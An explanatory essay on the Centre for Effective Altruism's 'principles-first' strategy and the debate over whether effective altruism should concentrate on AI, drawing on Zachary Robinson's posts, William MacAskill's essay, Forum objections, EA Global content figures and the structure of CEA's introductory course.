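# The Centre for Effective Altruism's principles-first strategy and the case for an AI-focused effective altruism

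## What is the Centre for Effective Altruism, and what did it commit to in 2024?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a loose set of ideas about using evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible with limited time and money. It took shape about 15 years ago. Some members give a tenth of their income to charity, and others choose careers by how much good they expect to do. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped start the movement, writes in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Singer, 2026) that it has tens of thousands of members, and that they have donated $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives.

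People in EA call the broad problems they work on cause areas. Global health and development includes preventing malaria and reducing exposure to lead. Animal welfare mostly means farmed animals, and campaigners in the movement have helped get hundreds of millions of hens out of cages. AI safety is work to stop advanced AI from causing serious harm, through technical research or policy. Biosecurity deals with the risk of pandemics, including engineered ones. AI safety and biosecurity are often grouped under existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's potential.

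The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is the nonprofit that runs much of what these people share. Its chief executive, Zachary Robinson (2024), in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*, listed five programs:

- Events. CEA runs the EA Global conferences (EAG) and supports the EAGx conferences, which local communities organize.
- Groups. It funds and advises hundreds of local groups, from university clubs to national organizations, and runs introductory courses online.
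- Online. It builds and moderates the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, and produces a newsletter.
- Community health. Its staff try to prevent and resolve interpersonal problems, and members can bring complaints to them.
- Communications. It deals with journalists and helps other people in EA to explain their work.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Meet the team* page now also lists a separate courses team and EA Funds, which lets donors pool their money for a cause and has specialists choose the grants.

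### FTX and the search for a chief executive

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and a court later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been the public face of EA, and FTX money had paid for a burst of growth. The movement had grown steadily until then and had several difficult years afterwards, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Robinson later wrote on the Forum that EA's core institutions lost tens of millions of dollars and years of people's work. By an analysis he called extremely rough, over 70% of EA-related press stories were positive in the three months before the collapse, and over 70% were negative in the three months after.

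At this point CEA was part of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States that hosted several EA projects, including the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. Effective Ventures had itself been called the Centre for Effective Altruism until its board changed the name. These two charities faced the legal and financial trouble over FTX, and the American one appointed Robinson as its interim chief executive, a step it explained in *Announcing interim CEOs of EVF*. After settling with the FTX estate, Effective Ventures decided to turn its projects into separate organizations and published the plan in *EV updates*.

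Meanwhile, CEA needed a permanent chief executive. A three-person committee considered hundreds of candidates, ran dozens of blinded work tests, and recommended Robinson, who took the job in February 2024. Some people were unimpressed that such a long search had ended with an obvious insider. Robinson already ran one of CEA's parent charities and had previously been chief of staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), CEA's largest funder. One committee member acknowledged that he had been among their five or ten most promising people from the start.

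Robinson said in his opening talk at EA Global London that year, *Three journeys for effective altruism*, that the search committee had been "open to choosing a CEO who only focused on AI". He said that he and CEA were instead committed to a principles-first EA community.

Robinson made this choice even though, by 2024, he had come to rank AI safety first among causes. He had once dismissed it as a delusion of privileged technology workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. His commitment therefore reflects his view of what CEA is for, rather than a judgement about how much AI matters.

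### What "principles-first" means

The EA Infrastructure Fund, a grantmaker that is now part of CEA through EA Funds, used the term before Robinson did. The fund applied it to work with people who want to improve the world impartially, "without presupposing specific empirical beliefs about the world". Its examples of such beliefs were whether shrimp can feel and when we will have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do almost any cognitive task about as well as a skilled human. The person who wrote that wording put no more care into it than into an ordinary blog post, and hoped that nobody would make it canonical.

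When Robinson asked longer-serving CEA staff what "principles-first" meant, he found no consensus. He acknowledged that his own interpretation, which is based on four principles, might differ from his predecessor's.

Scope sensitivity means giving more weight to helping more individuals, so saving ten lives matters more than saving one, and saving a thousand matters far more than saving ten. A donor who follows this principle when choosing between two equally expensive health programs considers how many people each would save before considering which has the more moving story.

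Scout mindset means trying to find out what is true instead of defending what one already thinks. Robinson's change of mind about AI is a fair example. A friend had argued the case to him for years without persuading him. He eventually changed his mind through many hours of talking with people who disagreed with him about causes but shared his way of thinking about them.

Robinson uses "impartiality" to mean helping those who need it most, even if they are unlike the helper or out of sight. In practice this tends to mean helping people in poor countries, animals and future generations. In the London talk, he described people in and around EA who had each given a kidney to a stranger, several of them after hearing about another's donation.

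Recognition of tradeoffs means accepting that time and money are limited, so choosing to help in one way means choosing not to help in another. CEA faces this whenever it plans a conference, since a talk on AI policy takes a slot that could have gone to a talk on malaria.

Some readers on the Forum found the principles too vague to guide anyone. One objected that recognizing tradeoffs simply happens, that scope sensitivity looks like a part of impartiality, and that the list leaves out transparency, which the movement has always demanded of the charities it evaluates. Another replied that transparency is a good habit for an organization but not distinctive of EA, and that older writings spell the principles out in detail. The objection still has some force, at least for anyone hoping to predict CEA's behaviour, because two people could hold all four principles and disagree about whether to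 give nearly everything to AI or put chickens first. To learn what CEA meant to do, one has to look at what Robinson promised about causes.

### The promises of 2024

Robinson made these commitments in the London talk and then at greater length in the post of August 2024. CEA would promote the principles above any single cause or set of causes, and cause-specific work would not be its main focus. He wrote that EA is not AI safety, effective giving or longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority). He also thought that cause-specific field-building, which means recruiting and supporting people for one cause directly, could do a great deal of good, and he had no confidence in sweeping claims that either approach was much better. He thought both should exist, with CEA taking the principles-first approach.

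Robinson also ruled out being "principles only", because a community that only discussed how to do good would be missing the point. CEA wants people to apply the principles to actual problems, so someone has to decide which problems to include in an introductory course, or which specialist events deserve staff time. Robinson said that AI safety had received more attention than any other cause in such decisions. He expected that to continue and thought it was right, but he sometimes worried that it could go too far, and said he would not be surprised if the balance shifted.

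He promised the other causes a "meaningful stake". He named global health and development, animal welfare and biosecurity in the London talk, and in August he added that people in all of EA's core causes should be able to find value in CEA's work and feel that others value their work.

Robinson set no numerical threshold for these commitments, so it is unclear when a conference program would break them, and people could later disagree considerably about what counts as "meaningful". It is easier to hold CEA to his descriptions of how its programs work. The Forum does not approve or reject posts by cause. Admission to EA Global depends on how well applicants understand the principles and act on them, so people working on unusual causes can get in if they can make a case for their work. CEA had earlier tried an EA Global in the Bay Area devoted to global catastrophic risks, but Robinson has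 since told a Forum user that no planned EA Global has an explicit cause focus.

### Stewardship and growth

In March 2025 Robinson and his chief of staff, Oscar Howie, published a strategy for 2025 and 2026 that restated the choice more bluntly. They wrote that CEA would carry on as one organization and would not wind down, break up or rename itself. It also would not become an AI organization or refocus on any other particular cause. They again recalled that the board and search committee had been open to alternative directions, so these were real options.

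The newer part was stewardship. Robinson had used the word in London, mostly to reassure people that CEA did not mean to run the movement. Robinson and Howie now explained what it involved. Before Robinson arrived, CEA had concentrated on providing infrastructure and support. As a steward, it would also take responsibility for things no single organization looks after, such as setting goals for the whole community, repairing EA's reputation and finding a wider range of funders. They said this did not mean owning the movement, so others could also lead and could run rival forums and conferences. But if nobody else did something EA needed, CEA's staff should make sure it happened.

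Robinson wrote in August 2024 that he saw the community as CEA's team, not its customers. Several Forum users objected, arguing that conferences, groups and a forum look very much like services to a community, and that CEA has influence only because the community treats it as a representative. In its 2025 strategy, CEA kept to Robinson's position, stating that it exists to serve the world and will accept friction with people in EA where it thinks the greater good requires it. CEA also expected that helping the community would nearly always be its best way of doing good, which reduces the disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

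A later dispute gives some idea of stewardship in practice. CEA has no authority over other EA organizations, but it controls access to the places where they meet recruits. When the funding platform Manifund hired one of the people convicted over the FTX fraud, Robinson acknowledged that nobody runs EA and that Manifund could hire whomever it liked. But he announced that CEA would not give Manifund a platform at its programs, including recruiting booths, for the foreseeable future.

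CEA's stewardship also has limits. After 80,000 Hours turned its strategy towards AGI in 2025, people asked who would provide career advice that did not favour one cause. Robinson wanted such advice to exist, but he thought CEA was the wrong organisation to provide it for now because it lacked the staff and had other priorities.

The other addition was growth, which CEA had deliberately put aside during 2024 while it hired more than 20 people and cut its spending by $5.9 million, or 24%. Now it would make the first concerted effort since FTX's collapse to enlarge the movement. It planned to expand programs that already worked well, such as the conferences, improve weaker ones, such as the online courses, try new ones, and help other organizations grow. Robinson and Howie warned that more people means more chances of a bad actor or a scandal, and that newcomers can change a community's culture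 for the worse. To make growth last, they also wanted a better public image for EA, more varied funding and a stronger CEA.

The growth plan matters to the argument about AI because recruiting people under the name of EA means betting staff and money that the principles, rather than any single cause, are worth bringing people to. A group that only maintains a forum and some conferences has less need to be precise about what EA is.

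### Where things stood in late 2026

Robinson and Howie (2026) reported in *Building sustainable momentum* that CEA had beaten its 2025 growth targets, and called the recommitment to principles-first the first major strategic decision of Robinson's tenure. They also described CEA's merger with EA Funds, which took effect in July 2025. The merger has put cause-specific grantmaking inside a principles-first organization. The team page lists seven people working on an Animal Welfare Fund and a head for a Transformative AI Fund that makes grants to reduce existential risks.

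CEA's departure from Effective Ventures has taken longer than planned. CEA announced it in January 2024, in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures*, and *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (Calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025) gave a target date of 1 July 2025. CEA missed that date. In early 2026 it was the last project left inside the parent charity and was aiming to leave in early to mid-2026. EV UK (2025), the British half of Effective Ventures, said in its accounts that it expected to wind down in 2026 or later. By late November 2026 CEA had its own three-person board, and one employee's biography described the spin-out as something he had worked on in the past. This suggests the move is finished or nearly finished, but CEA does not appear to have announced its completion.

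CEA also does not appear to have published a strategy for 2027, although its current one runs out at the end of 2026. It has promised much more ambitious growth goals from 2027 onwards, and *CEA is growing again* described 2026 as the year for laying the foundations. Neither that report nor Robinson and Howie's explains how CEA will weigh causes after 2026. In November 2026, Robinson was still giving much the same answer as in 2024. He told the news agency AFP, in the article that eNCA carried, that AI safety gets the most emphasis but that it would be false to say that EA is AI safety.

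## Should effective altruism promote principles or concentrate on AI?

Robinson ranks AI first among causes and is inclined to give it much more weight than other existential risks. He therefore has to persuade people who share this view that somebody should still promote EA in general, when the same staff and money could go to recruiting for AI safety.

### Robinson's three arguments

Robinson worries that outreach for a single cause would never attract people who want to do more good with their careers or donations but don't yet have a particular problem in mind. He was one of them. While he was working at a start-up, his friend tried and failed to interest him in AI. A job at Open Philanthropy drew him in because he could ask how to help others most, even though the job was mainly about global health, which didn't especially interest him either. He accepts that other people find the philosophy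 off-putting but get excited about a specific cause.

A community that cares about principles can also change its mind about causes. Robinson credits this habit with some of EA's best work, including the farmed-animal campaigns and the early attention to pandemics and AI, and he expects EA to need it again. He wrote that a community devoted purely to making AI safe would be much less able to deal with other problems that new technology might bring, such as how to govern a world with AGI or what to do about digital minds that can feel.

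Robinson also thinks people working on different causes learn from each other. AI safety advocates have asked experienced animal-welfare campaigners how to approach regulation and how to get companies to adopt safety measures voluntarily, and he doubts the two groups would have worked together without EA. Members also meet people who share their values but chose a different cause. Someone who joins a malaria charity because of a malaria campaign rarely has their choice of cause challenged in this way.

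The argument that the top cause may change over time is the hardest for supporters of an AI-only effective altruism to answer, because even someone who is certain that AI comes first today can accept it.

### What the surveys can show

Robinson supported these arguments with two figures. In *Three journeys for effective altruism*, he cited a survey by the research organization Rethink Priorities in which 73% of respondents said that ideas related to EA had mattered more than any specific cause in getting them involved. In the August post, he added that 42% of respondents to the 2019 EA Survey had prioritized a different cause when they first joined. He inferred that at least thousands of people had switched causes.

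Both surveys reached people who had joined EA and stayed long enough to answer questions about it, so they were likely to say that EA's ideas drew them in. The surveys probably missed students who heard about AI risk from a campus AI safety group and went straight into a research fellowship, as well as people who came to one EA meeting, found the principles cold and went to work for an animal charity. Robinson cites no direct comparison of the two approaches, which would be needed to find out whether single-cause outreach misses people. Such a comparison could involve spending the same amount on each and counting how many people are doing useful work a few years later.

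The 42% figure is better evidence because it measures change in the same people. It suggests that many members don't just defend the cause they arrived with. But the change could come from careful thought or from pressure on newcomers to adopt whichever cause has the most prestige. The survey also predates the FTX collapse and the AI boom, so it may not describe people who joined later.

### The objections Robinson accepts

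Robinson also listed four reasons for moving resources to specific causes, or for letting EA split up:

- EA has real problems with diversity, echo chambers and conflicts of interest, and perhaps nobody will fix them.
- A connected community shares its risks. A scandal in AI safety can hurt animal campaigners, and critics may attack an AI researcher for not being vegan.
- Some people take the principles too far, by trying to maximize one thing at any cost or by working themselves sick.
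- Some causes may simply be much more important than others, in which case a narrow focus lets people build expertise and the right relationships.

He replied that people should improve EA rather than abandon it, and that he couldn't see a high-impact community outside EA without flaws. This is a reasonable answer to the complaints about EA's culture, but it doesn't address the point about narrow focus. If AI matters far more than everything else, and people have only a few years to influence it, then improving EA could be a poor use of those years even if its flaws can be fixed.

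Robinson thinks organizations such as CEA, 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy should use a variety of approaches, and that promoting principles very likely deserves some of the effort. Many people who want more attention to AI could accept that. If they disagree with him, it is about how much effort each approach should get, which he did not specify.

### What people mean by an AI-focused EA

Proposals for an AI-focused effective altruism vary, and they would have quite different effects on CEA. One is only about recruitment. In *EA and Longtermism*, a memo written in July 2022 and published in 2023, Claire Zabel suggested that people in EA who already put existential risk first should talk more in their outreach about existential risk and transformative technology, and less about EA and longtermism. The memo's full title calls these ideas "not a crux for saving the world", meaning that a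 person can decide to work on the dangers without accepting either. When she wrote it, Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that funded longtermist community-building, but she presented the memo as her own hypothesis, not as the grantmaker's position.

Barnes (2023) noted in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* that, by November 2023, EA organizations were moving the same way. Open Philanthropy, for example, had renamed its community-growth team after global catastrophic risks, dropping EA and longtermism from the name. Barnes was mildly against the shift, but quite unsure. He thought it might bring more resources to work on catastrophic risks but harm other longtermist projects and the quality of the community's thinking.

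A more drastic view is that EA can now fade away, since AI safety has its own institutions and momentum. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, William MacAskill (2025), a philosopher and one of EA's founders, reported hearing this from people heavily involved in AI safety, including at Constellation, a shared office for such work. In the most sympathetic version he gives, EA spotted the importance of AI about ten years early, and people who have found the key problem of their time can stop exploring and work on it. MacAskill rejects the view, so he may not have presented it in its strongest form. But it does seem to assume that the exploring is finished, which Robinson denies in arguing for adaptability.

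80,000 Hours took another route in 2025. It made helping the transition to AGI go well its focus, but Arden Koehler, who runs its web program, argued that her team should keep teaching EA ideas and sending people to the EA community. This was her own view, though it shapes her team's strategy. She gave reasons that somebody who cared only about AI could accept:

- Nobody yet knows which projects will help, so the field needs people who can think for themselves and change course. She compared it to a start-up that is still testing its product, not a factory that only needs more workers. Fears about people using AI to seize power, for example, have come to the fore only recently.
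- AI will raise moral questions that common sense doesn't settle, such as whether AI systems should have rights. It also brings money, hype and power, and a community with explicit moral aims can help its members resist them.

Koehler considered alternatives to EA. She found the rationalist community more interested in good reasoning than in doing good, and the professional AI safety field less inclined to reopen basic questions. A new, purpose-built movement might be better, but she expected it to take too long and probably fail. One critic replied that EA's work on AI safety had become a talent program for the AI company Anthropic, and that bringing in more young people wouldn't teach them to think flexibly. Another commenter disagreed, saying that people from EA made up over 80% of the staff on the least glamorous safety projects he had worked on. These are anecdotes, but the critic's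 worry is serious for Koehler's argument, which depends on EA making people harder to sway with money and status.

In CEA's response to 80,000 Hours, Howie wrote that he was sad to lose 80,000 Hours' direct help in looking after EA and that CEA might disagree with some details. But he also said that 80,000 Hours was applying EA principles by updating on new information. If he is right, two organizations can apply the same principles in good faith and reach opposite decisions about whether to specialize.

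### MacAskill's third way

MacAskill wrote his essay for the 2025 Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting of senior people from EA organizations. He rejected both letting EA fade and returning to its original causes. He wanted EA to adopt a broader mission, which was to help the world through the arrival of AGI and into a good society afterwards. This would be a major focus, though not the only one. The mission goes well beyond AI safety as people usually understand it. He keeps global health, factory farming, AI safety, biosecurity and work on EA itself, and adds eleven areas:

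- AI character (how AI systems should behave, and how far they should simply obey), AI welfare, and the economic and political rights of AIs.
- Coups by people who control powerful AI, the preservation of democracy, and gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence bit by bit without any sudden takeover.
- Persuasion by AI and its effects on what people believe, and the use of AI to improve reasoning, decisions and coordination.
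- The governance of space, s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale), and macrostrategy, which is research into the big-picture questions that should guide everything else.

He called the list illustrative and didn't want equal effort on each area. His main argument for it is that these areas are neglected. AI safety has fellowships that train researchers, and some employers pay newcomers around $1 million a year including equity, while almost nothing prepares people for many of the other areas. He also thinks typical EA habits, such as caring about scale and changing one's mind quickly, are useful in these areas. His main caution is that they have too few organizations to absorb many people yet. For now he expects most of those interested to pursue other careers and be ready to switch.

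His numbers are rough, and he puts "maybe" before most of them, but they are more specific than anything Robinson has offered. He suggests that about 30% or more of EA curricula should cover causes other than AI safety, biosecurity, animal welfare and global health. He also suggests that about 50% of EA's public debate online should concern the post-AGI transition, partly because the ideas are fresh and AI already attracts interest. In his view, about 15% of people should work mainly on the newer causes, rising to 30% or more over time, and at least half should keep in mind that they might move to them within a few years.

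These shares measure different things. The 30% for curricula excludes ordinary AI safety, so a course that followed the advice and kept its existing AI safety material could spend well over 30% of its time on AI. MacAskill doesn't say which old topics should get less time, and a course designer would have to decide that first.

He strongly agrees with the principles-first approach, but worries that in practice it can be "used as cover" for promoting the same causes as before. His evidence is thin, since he mentions only some conversations and online discussion, and one reader asked for a prominent example. Robinson's 2024 post doesn't fit his description, because it named post-AGI governance and digital sentience as problems that EA should be ready for. Still, Robinson had promised a meaningful stake to particular causes, all of them established, and people working on AI character have no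 such promise.

MacAskill uses Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, to show how a neutral rule can produce a very lopsided result. The firm will back companies in any sector, choosing those it expects to make the most money. By his estimate, about 90% of its recent companies have been AI companies, though the only source he could find put the share at over 50% for early 2024. The comparison is limited because Y Combinator eventually learns which companies made money, while nobody can check whether a year of work on AI welfare did more good than a year of work on malaria. An organization that can't check its results in this way has more reason to divide its resources among several causes.

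MacAskill doesn't want EA to focus entirely on AI either. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI won't arrive within ten years. In that case, the rapid growth in AI investment would have ended, the yearly chance of a breakthrough would drop, and EA would need to be in good condition for a much longer wait. He treats his own focus as a plan for the next five years.

### Culture or growth

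MacAskill and CEA differ most clearly in practice over growth. CEA's *Stewardship* strategy for 2025 and 2026 put growing the community first among its aims. MacAskill also values growth and was glad that it had picked up, but he thought that improving EA's culture, meaning how well it turns money and labour into good results, would now do more. He argued that recruitment takes years to produce results, and there may not be that much time. He also expected more money regardless of recruitment, because hundreds of people with stakes in AI companies would soon have large sums to give away. Finally, he thought that culture gets neglected because growth is much easier to measure.

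In a footnote he borrowed a formula from economics:

V = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

V is the value that EA produces, K its money, L its labour, and A its culture, institutions and knowledge. The exponent α sets how much money counts relative to labour. As K and L increase, any given improvement in A is worth more, which is MacAskill's point. But a 10% improvement in A raises V by 10%, and so does a 10% increase in both money and labour, so this simple version alone gives no reason to favour culture. His case for culture therefore also depends on his assumptions that a bigger EA has diminishing returns, because it has already taken the best opportunities, and that there are some easy ways to improve A. The second assumption is a judgement about the state of EA, and he caveats the whole model by saying that he isn't an economist.

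His examples of easy improvements were mostly about public discussion. He found the EA Forum underwhelming and thought that many of EA's best thinkers had stopped engaging with it. He blamed part of this on a "PR mentality" after FTX, in which people asked what was good for EA's brand before asking what was true and important. He also had the impression that EA's communications staff wanted to play down its focus on AI. These criticisms bore directly on CEA's work, since it had made EA's public image one of its priorities.

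### Objections to the third way

NickLaing, a Forum user, thought that MacAskill was judging EA by its ideas and overlooking the people already doing good work. He pointed to progress against factory farming and to the record $310 million that the charity evaluator GiveWell had raised in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. He wrote that new ideas come in waves and that big charities take decades to build. He was wary of pushing people towards the next cause just as they had become useful in their current one.

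MacAskill answered that he hadn't meant to assess the whole movement, and that EA is about doing the most good, not just a lot. He thinks the next two decades will more likely than not bring more change than the last couple of centuries, so he would be very surprised if EA's old priorities were still the right ones. Some of his new areas may disappoint, but he is confident that others won't. This is a good reply for anyone who shares his forecast, but it doesn't really answer the worry about people abandoning hard-won experience. His advice that most people should wait before switching partly addresses that worry.

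A different objection comes from people who think AI will probably take over, to whom preventing a takeover may seem like the only thing that matters. One reader responded with an example in which there is a 90% chance of a takeover and, if humanity avoids that, a 90% chance that it wastes most of the future's value anyway. The chance of a very good future is then 1%. Eliminating either danger would raise it to 10%, but halving both would raise it to about 30%. MacAskill replied with numbers less favorable to this argument, keeping the 90% risk of takeover but assuming that the other problems would destroy only half of the future's value. Eliminating takeover risk then gives 50% of the possible value, and halving both problems gives 41%. Even so, he thought that halving two problems would probably be easier than eliminating one, so working on both still made sense.

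Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that some of the new problems could be solved without pausing AI development, perhaps for decades. Solving the problem of AI welfare, for instance, may require understanding consciousness. He feared that EA would create a group of people whose jobs and status depended on having solutions, and who would make it harder to agree on a pause. MacAskill supports slowing down and pausing at roughly human-level AI, but he expects the benefits of extra time to diminish. He thinks going from six months to a year is worth at least as much as going from one decade to two, and is far easier to achieve.

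Wei Dai disagreed that the benefit of extra time tails off, because several problems may all need solving. In his example, a problem has a 50% chance of being solved with no extra time, and each extra decade halves the chance of failure. For one problem, the first decade adds 25 percentage points and the second adds about 13. If four such problems all need solving, the chance of success rises from 6% to 32% after one decade and 59% after two, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first. The value of a long pause therefore depends on how many of MacAskill's areas are essential, which nobody in the exchange could say.

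Someone who works on gradual disempowerment also said they wouldn't press a button that doubled the number of people in these fields if the newcomers mostly judged actions by their consequences, as people in EA tend to. This person worried that such newcomers might frame the problems badly from the start. Another commenter was wary of making EA the hub for this work, partly because EA probably attracts people who are too sure that one kind of altruism is right. MacAskill replied that EA shouldn't be the only hub, but that almost nobody was currently working on these problems.

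### How far apart are MacAskill and Robinson?

Robinson and MacAskill agree more than the phrase "AI-focused EA" suggests. Both put AI first, want work on the other causes to continue, and think EA's main strength is that it can change direction. Each thanked the other for help with his text. They disagree about how committed a principles-first organization should be to its existing causes. Robinson has promised those causes a continuing place, while MacAskill thinks the list of causes is already out of date and wants it to be open to revision.

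CEA does not appear to have published a direct reply to MacAskill's essay, or to have accepted or rejected his percentages. The closest thing to a reply is a comment from a Forum staff member asking readers how the site could encourage more discussion of post-AGI governance. CEA has kept to its plan for growth. Robinson and Howie reported that the number of people engaging with its programs rose by 20–25% in 2025 at every level of involvement, against targets of 7.5–10%, after two years of moderate decline. *CEA is growing again* emphasized achieving this without lowering the programs' standards, which addresses a concern about quality but not MacAskill's point about where additional effort should go.

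MacAskill sounded more cheerful in February 2026, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast (*Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, 2026). He could point to strong growth in EA, including about $1.8 billion moved to effective charities in a year. He still thought the neglected problems needed EA's way of thinking. He expected AI rights and welfare to become a mainstream issue within five years, and said that most AI companies had too few people working on AI character.

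The sharpest criticism of CEA in 2026 came from a former employee who wanted it to pay more attention to principles. This critic ran CEA's grants to community builders from 2018 to 2021 and judged them largely by whether group members got promising jobs. The critic later thought this was a mistake, because it gave organizers a reason to steer people towards careers CEA would recognize as high-impact, whether or not those careers suited them. The critic thought CEA's focus on growth carried the same risk, and that anyone who mainly wanted to move people into AI safety should recruit for it openly. Much of this rests on personal impressions, and the critic didn't know whether CEA still judged grants that way. Still, some of the 42% who changed cause may have done so because organizers had an incentive to steer them.

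## How have CEA's conferences, courses and groups divided attention between causes?

CEA's most detailed published figures are for the 2023 EA Global conferences. Robinson reported that 33% of the content on the three main stages dealt with topics common to all causes, such as growing EA, choosing between causes, and skills. Of the rest, 64% was about reducing existential risk, 21% about global health and development, and 15% about animal welfare. These come to about 43%, 14% and 10% of all main-stage content, respectively.

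Robinson did not say how much of the 43% was about AI and how much was about other existential risks. He also left out meetups, workshops and speed meetings, and said that including them would raise the cross-cause share. His figures therefore can't be used to work out how much of an EA Global was about AI. They show that existential risk got about three times as much of the main stages as global health did, and over four times as much as animal welfare.

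CEA does not appear to have published comparable figures for 2024, 2025 or 2026. The closest is a forecast for EA Global London 2024. CEA expected about half the content to cover AI and other global catastrophic risks, which are dangers that could do terrible damage worldwide even if humanity survives. It also expected most attendees to be working on those risks, as at earlier London conferences. CEA didn't say whether the content forecast covered only the main stages, so it isn't evidence of a rise from 43%.

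A conference can also favor one cause without anyone intending it. The organizer of one EAGx conference admitted that the team had not covered as wide a variety of causes as it had hoped. Halfway through the planning, the organizer had asked a colleague from AI safety to specialize in AI content. That colleague could focus entirely on AI, while the organizer divided time between all the other causes and the rest of the job. At EA Global, by contrast, Angelina Li recalls in *10 years of EA Global* that the team wanted more animal welfare content when she took over the program.

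### The 2024 Bay Area experiment

In February 2024 CEA ran its first EA Global devoted to global catastrophic risks, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its main funders cared most about those risks and liked the idea. The events team also wanted to try single-cause events. It had run retreats on catastrophic risks and on effective giving, and had looked into a conference on global health. The Bay Area conference already attracted mostly AI safety people, and attendees from other causes had complained of finding few colleagues there. Labelling the conference by cause would at least let them know what to expect.

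CEA kept the EA Global name because it doubted that a conference on catastrophic risks would attract many people who wouldn't come to an EA Global anyway. It thought an AI safety conference without EA branding was more likely to reach outsiders, but its events staff weren't AI experts and would probably have needed a partner organization to run one.

The head of another EA community-building organization called the announcement "quite corrosive" to the aim of building a broad movement around EA's principles. This critic strongly supported recruiting for single causes but wanted CEA's sister organizations to do it. Another Forum user thought the theme was a natural choice for the Bay Area and mainly regretted that the Americas might have no general EA Global that year. CEA later scheduled one in Boston for November.

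CEA's *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 (Global Catastrophic Risks)* reports survey answers from 184 of the event's 820 attendees, a lower response rate than usual. Of those who answered, 37% found the event more valuable than a standard EA Global, 34% about as valuable and 9% less valuable, while the other 20% had never been to one. Respondents made slightly fewer new connections than the 2023 average (9.05 against 9.72), but about as many that they expected to help their work (4.15 against 4.09). They were about as likely to recommend the event (8.78 out of 10 against 8.70).

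These results are decent, but the people who lost most from the theme probably didn't attend, so the survey wouldn't have included them. CEA had told people working on other causes that they could still apply but would find the event less useful. A couple of first-time attendees with long careers said they came because of the theme, and CEA acknowledged that it might have lost similar people from other causes. Around 90% of respondents thought they would probably have come without the theme, so the theme doesn't seem to have brought in many new people. Some respondents complained that AI got too much attention compared with other catastrophic risks.

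The Bay Area conference of February 2025 had no theme. Haupt (2025), in *EAGs are back to being a cause area buffet?*, asked about the change because people interested in global health or animal welfare wanted to know whether they should go. Robinson replied that CEA would love to have them. CEA does not appear to have given a detailed reason for dropping the theme. A staff member said CEA had no current plans to repeat the experiment but would keep looking into other cause-specific events. Dropping the theme probably did little by itself to change who attends, since the Bay Area conference had attracted AI safety people long before it had one.

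### Admissions, partner events and the 2026 conferences

CEA judges applicants by EA's principles and uses a single application for all of a year's EA Global conferences. It explained in *EA Global 2026 applications now open* that anyone it approves can register for every conference that year. CEA used one process even in 2024, when one of the conferences was about catastrophic risks, and an applicant working on malaria had the same chance of admission to that conference as before. The mix of causes therefore depends heavily on who applies and which conference they choose.

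In *David Solar's quick takes*, Solar wrote that the bar for admission is lower than many people assume and encouraged anyone "working on or seriously exploring a high-impact problem" to apply. In 2024, about three quarters of undergraduate applicants got in. About half of the undergraduates applying for the first time got into the 2025 Bay Area conference. CEA does not appear to publish acceptance rates by cause, so outsiders can't check whether reviewers apply the same bar to chicken welfare campaigners and AI researchers.

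People from different causes may not talk to each other just because they attend the same conference. One animal advocate described EA Globals as three or four barely related conferences in one building. The advocate's most useful conversations were with other animal advocates, and they thought local meetings or small events on a specific overlap, such as AI and animals, would be cheaper ways to exchange ideas. CEA could test this by asking attendees whether they learned anything useful from people in other causes. The answer would matter for Robinson's defense of a multi-cause EA, which relies partly on such exchanges.

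CEA also helps to run smaller gatherings for specialists, which it calls partner events. By August 2024 these included two Summits on Existential Security and an Effective Giving Summit, according to Robinson. Forum users mention another existential security summit in 2026, a small event for leaders in that field. Robinson said he was interested in running more events on animal welfare or global health, but none of his examples was devoted to either. Partner events therefore probably focus more on existential risk than EA Global does, though three examples are too few for a reliable comparison.

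In 2026 CEA returned to San Francisco in February, expecting over 1,000 people, and to London in late May. Solar expected the London conference to be the biggest EA Global so far. The third conference took place in New York on 16–18 October, according to *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*. CEA's autumn calendar also included EAGx conferences in India, Oxford and Berlin, and smaller EA Summits in places such as Warsaw, Istanbul and South Africa. For 2027 it has announced conferences in San Francisco in March and London in May, and it hopes to add a third on the American East Coast.

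In an AFP article that eNCA published, Robinson pointed to attendance in New York as a sign that EA was recovering. AFP also met Nadav Brandes there, a genetics researcher who had found it "a little bit off-putting" when AI became a major EA cause and now thinks he was wrong. Robinson hopes for this kind of change of mind, but AFP's handful of interviews can't show how common it is.

Other evidence about the recent balance is weak and mixed. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Global* listing for New York in 2025 described the event as covering global health, animal welfare and AI safety, but its only cause label was "AI safety & policy". At that conference, 41 people pledged to give 10% of their income to effective charities and another 37 made a trial pledge, which suggests that it also worked well for donors. MIT FutureTech (2026), a research group that studies AI and the economy,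 reported that AI researchers at the London conference were very excited about its work, though such a group would naturally seek out people who work on AI.

### The introductory course

CEA's free online introduction to EA lasts eight weeks, and many local groups teach some version of it. Combining CEA's description in *Introductory program*, the outline in Williams College's *Introductory Fellowship* and Robinson's summary of 2024 gives this order:

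- Week 1 introduces the effectiveness mindset, which means thinking carefully about where time and money will help most.
- Week 2 covers differences in impact, with global poverty as the example.
- Week 3 asks whether animal suffering should count as well as human suffering. It also introduces expected value, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability.
- Week 4 is about existential risks, with a pandemic worse than COVID-19 as the example.
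- Week 5 covers longtermism and ways to forecast the future.
- Week 6 is about risks from AI.
- Weeks 7 and 8 deal with thinking for yourself, less common causes and putting the ideas into practice.

Robinson described week 4 slightly differently, as covering the "most important century" thesis, which holds that this century could shape the whole future, largely because of AI. By his account, AI probably gets more than one week. By main subject, global poverty and animals get one week each, while existential risk and the far future get three. This split favors the same causes as the 2023 conferences did, but students learn about global poverty and animals before they hear the case about AI.

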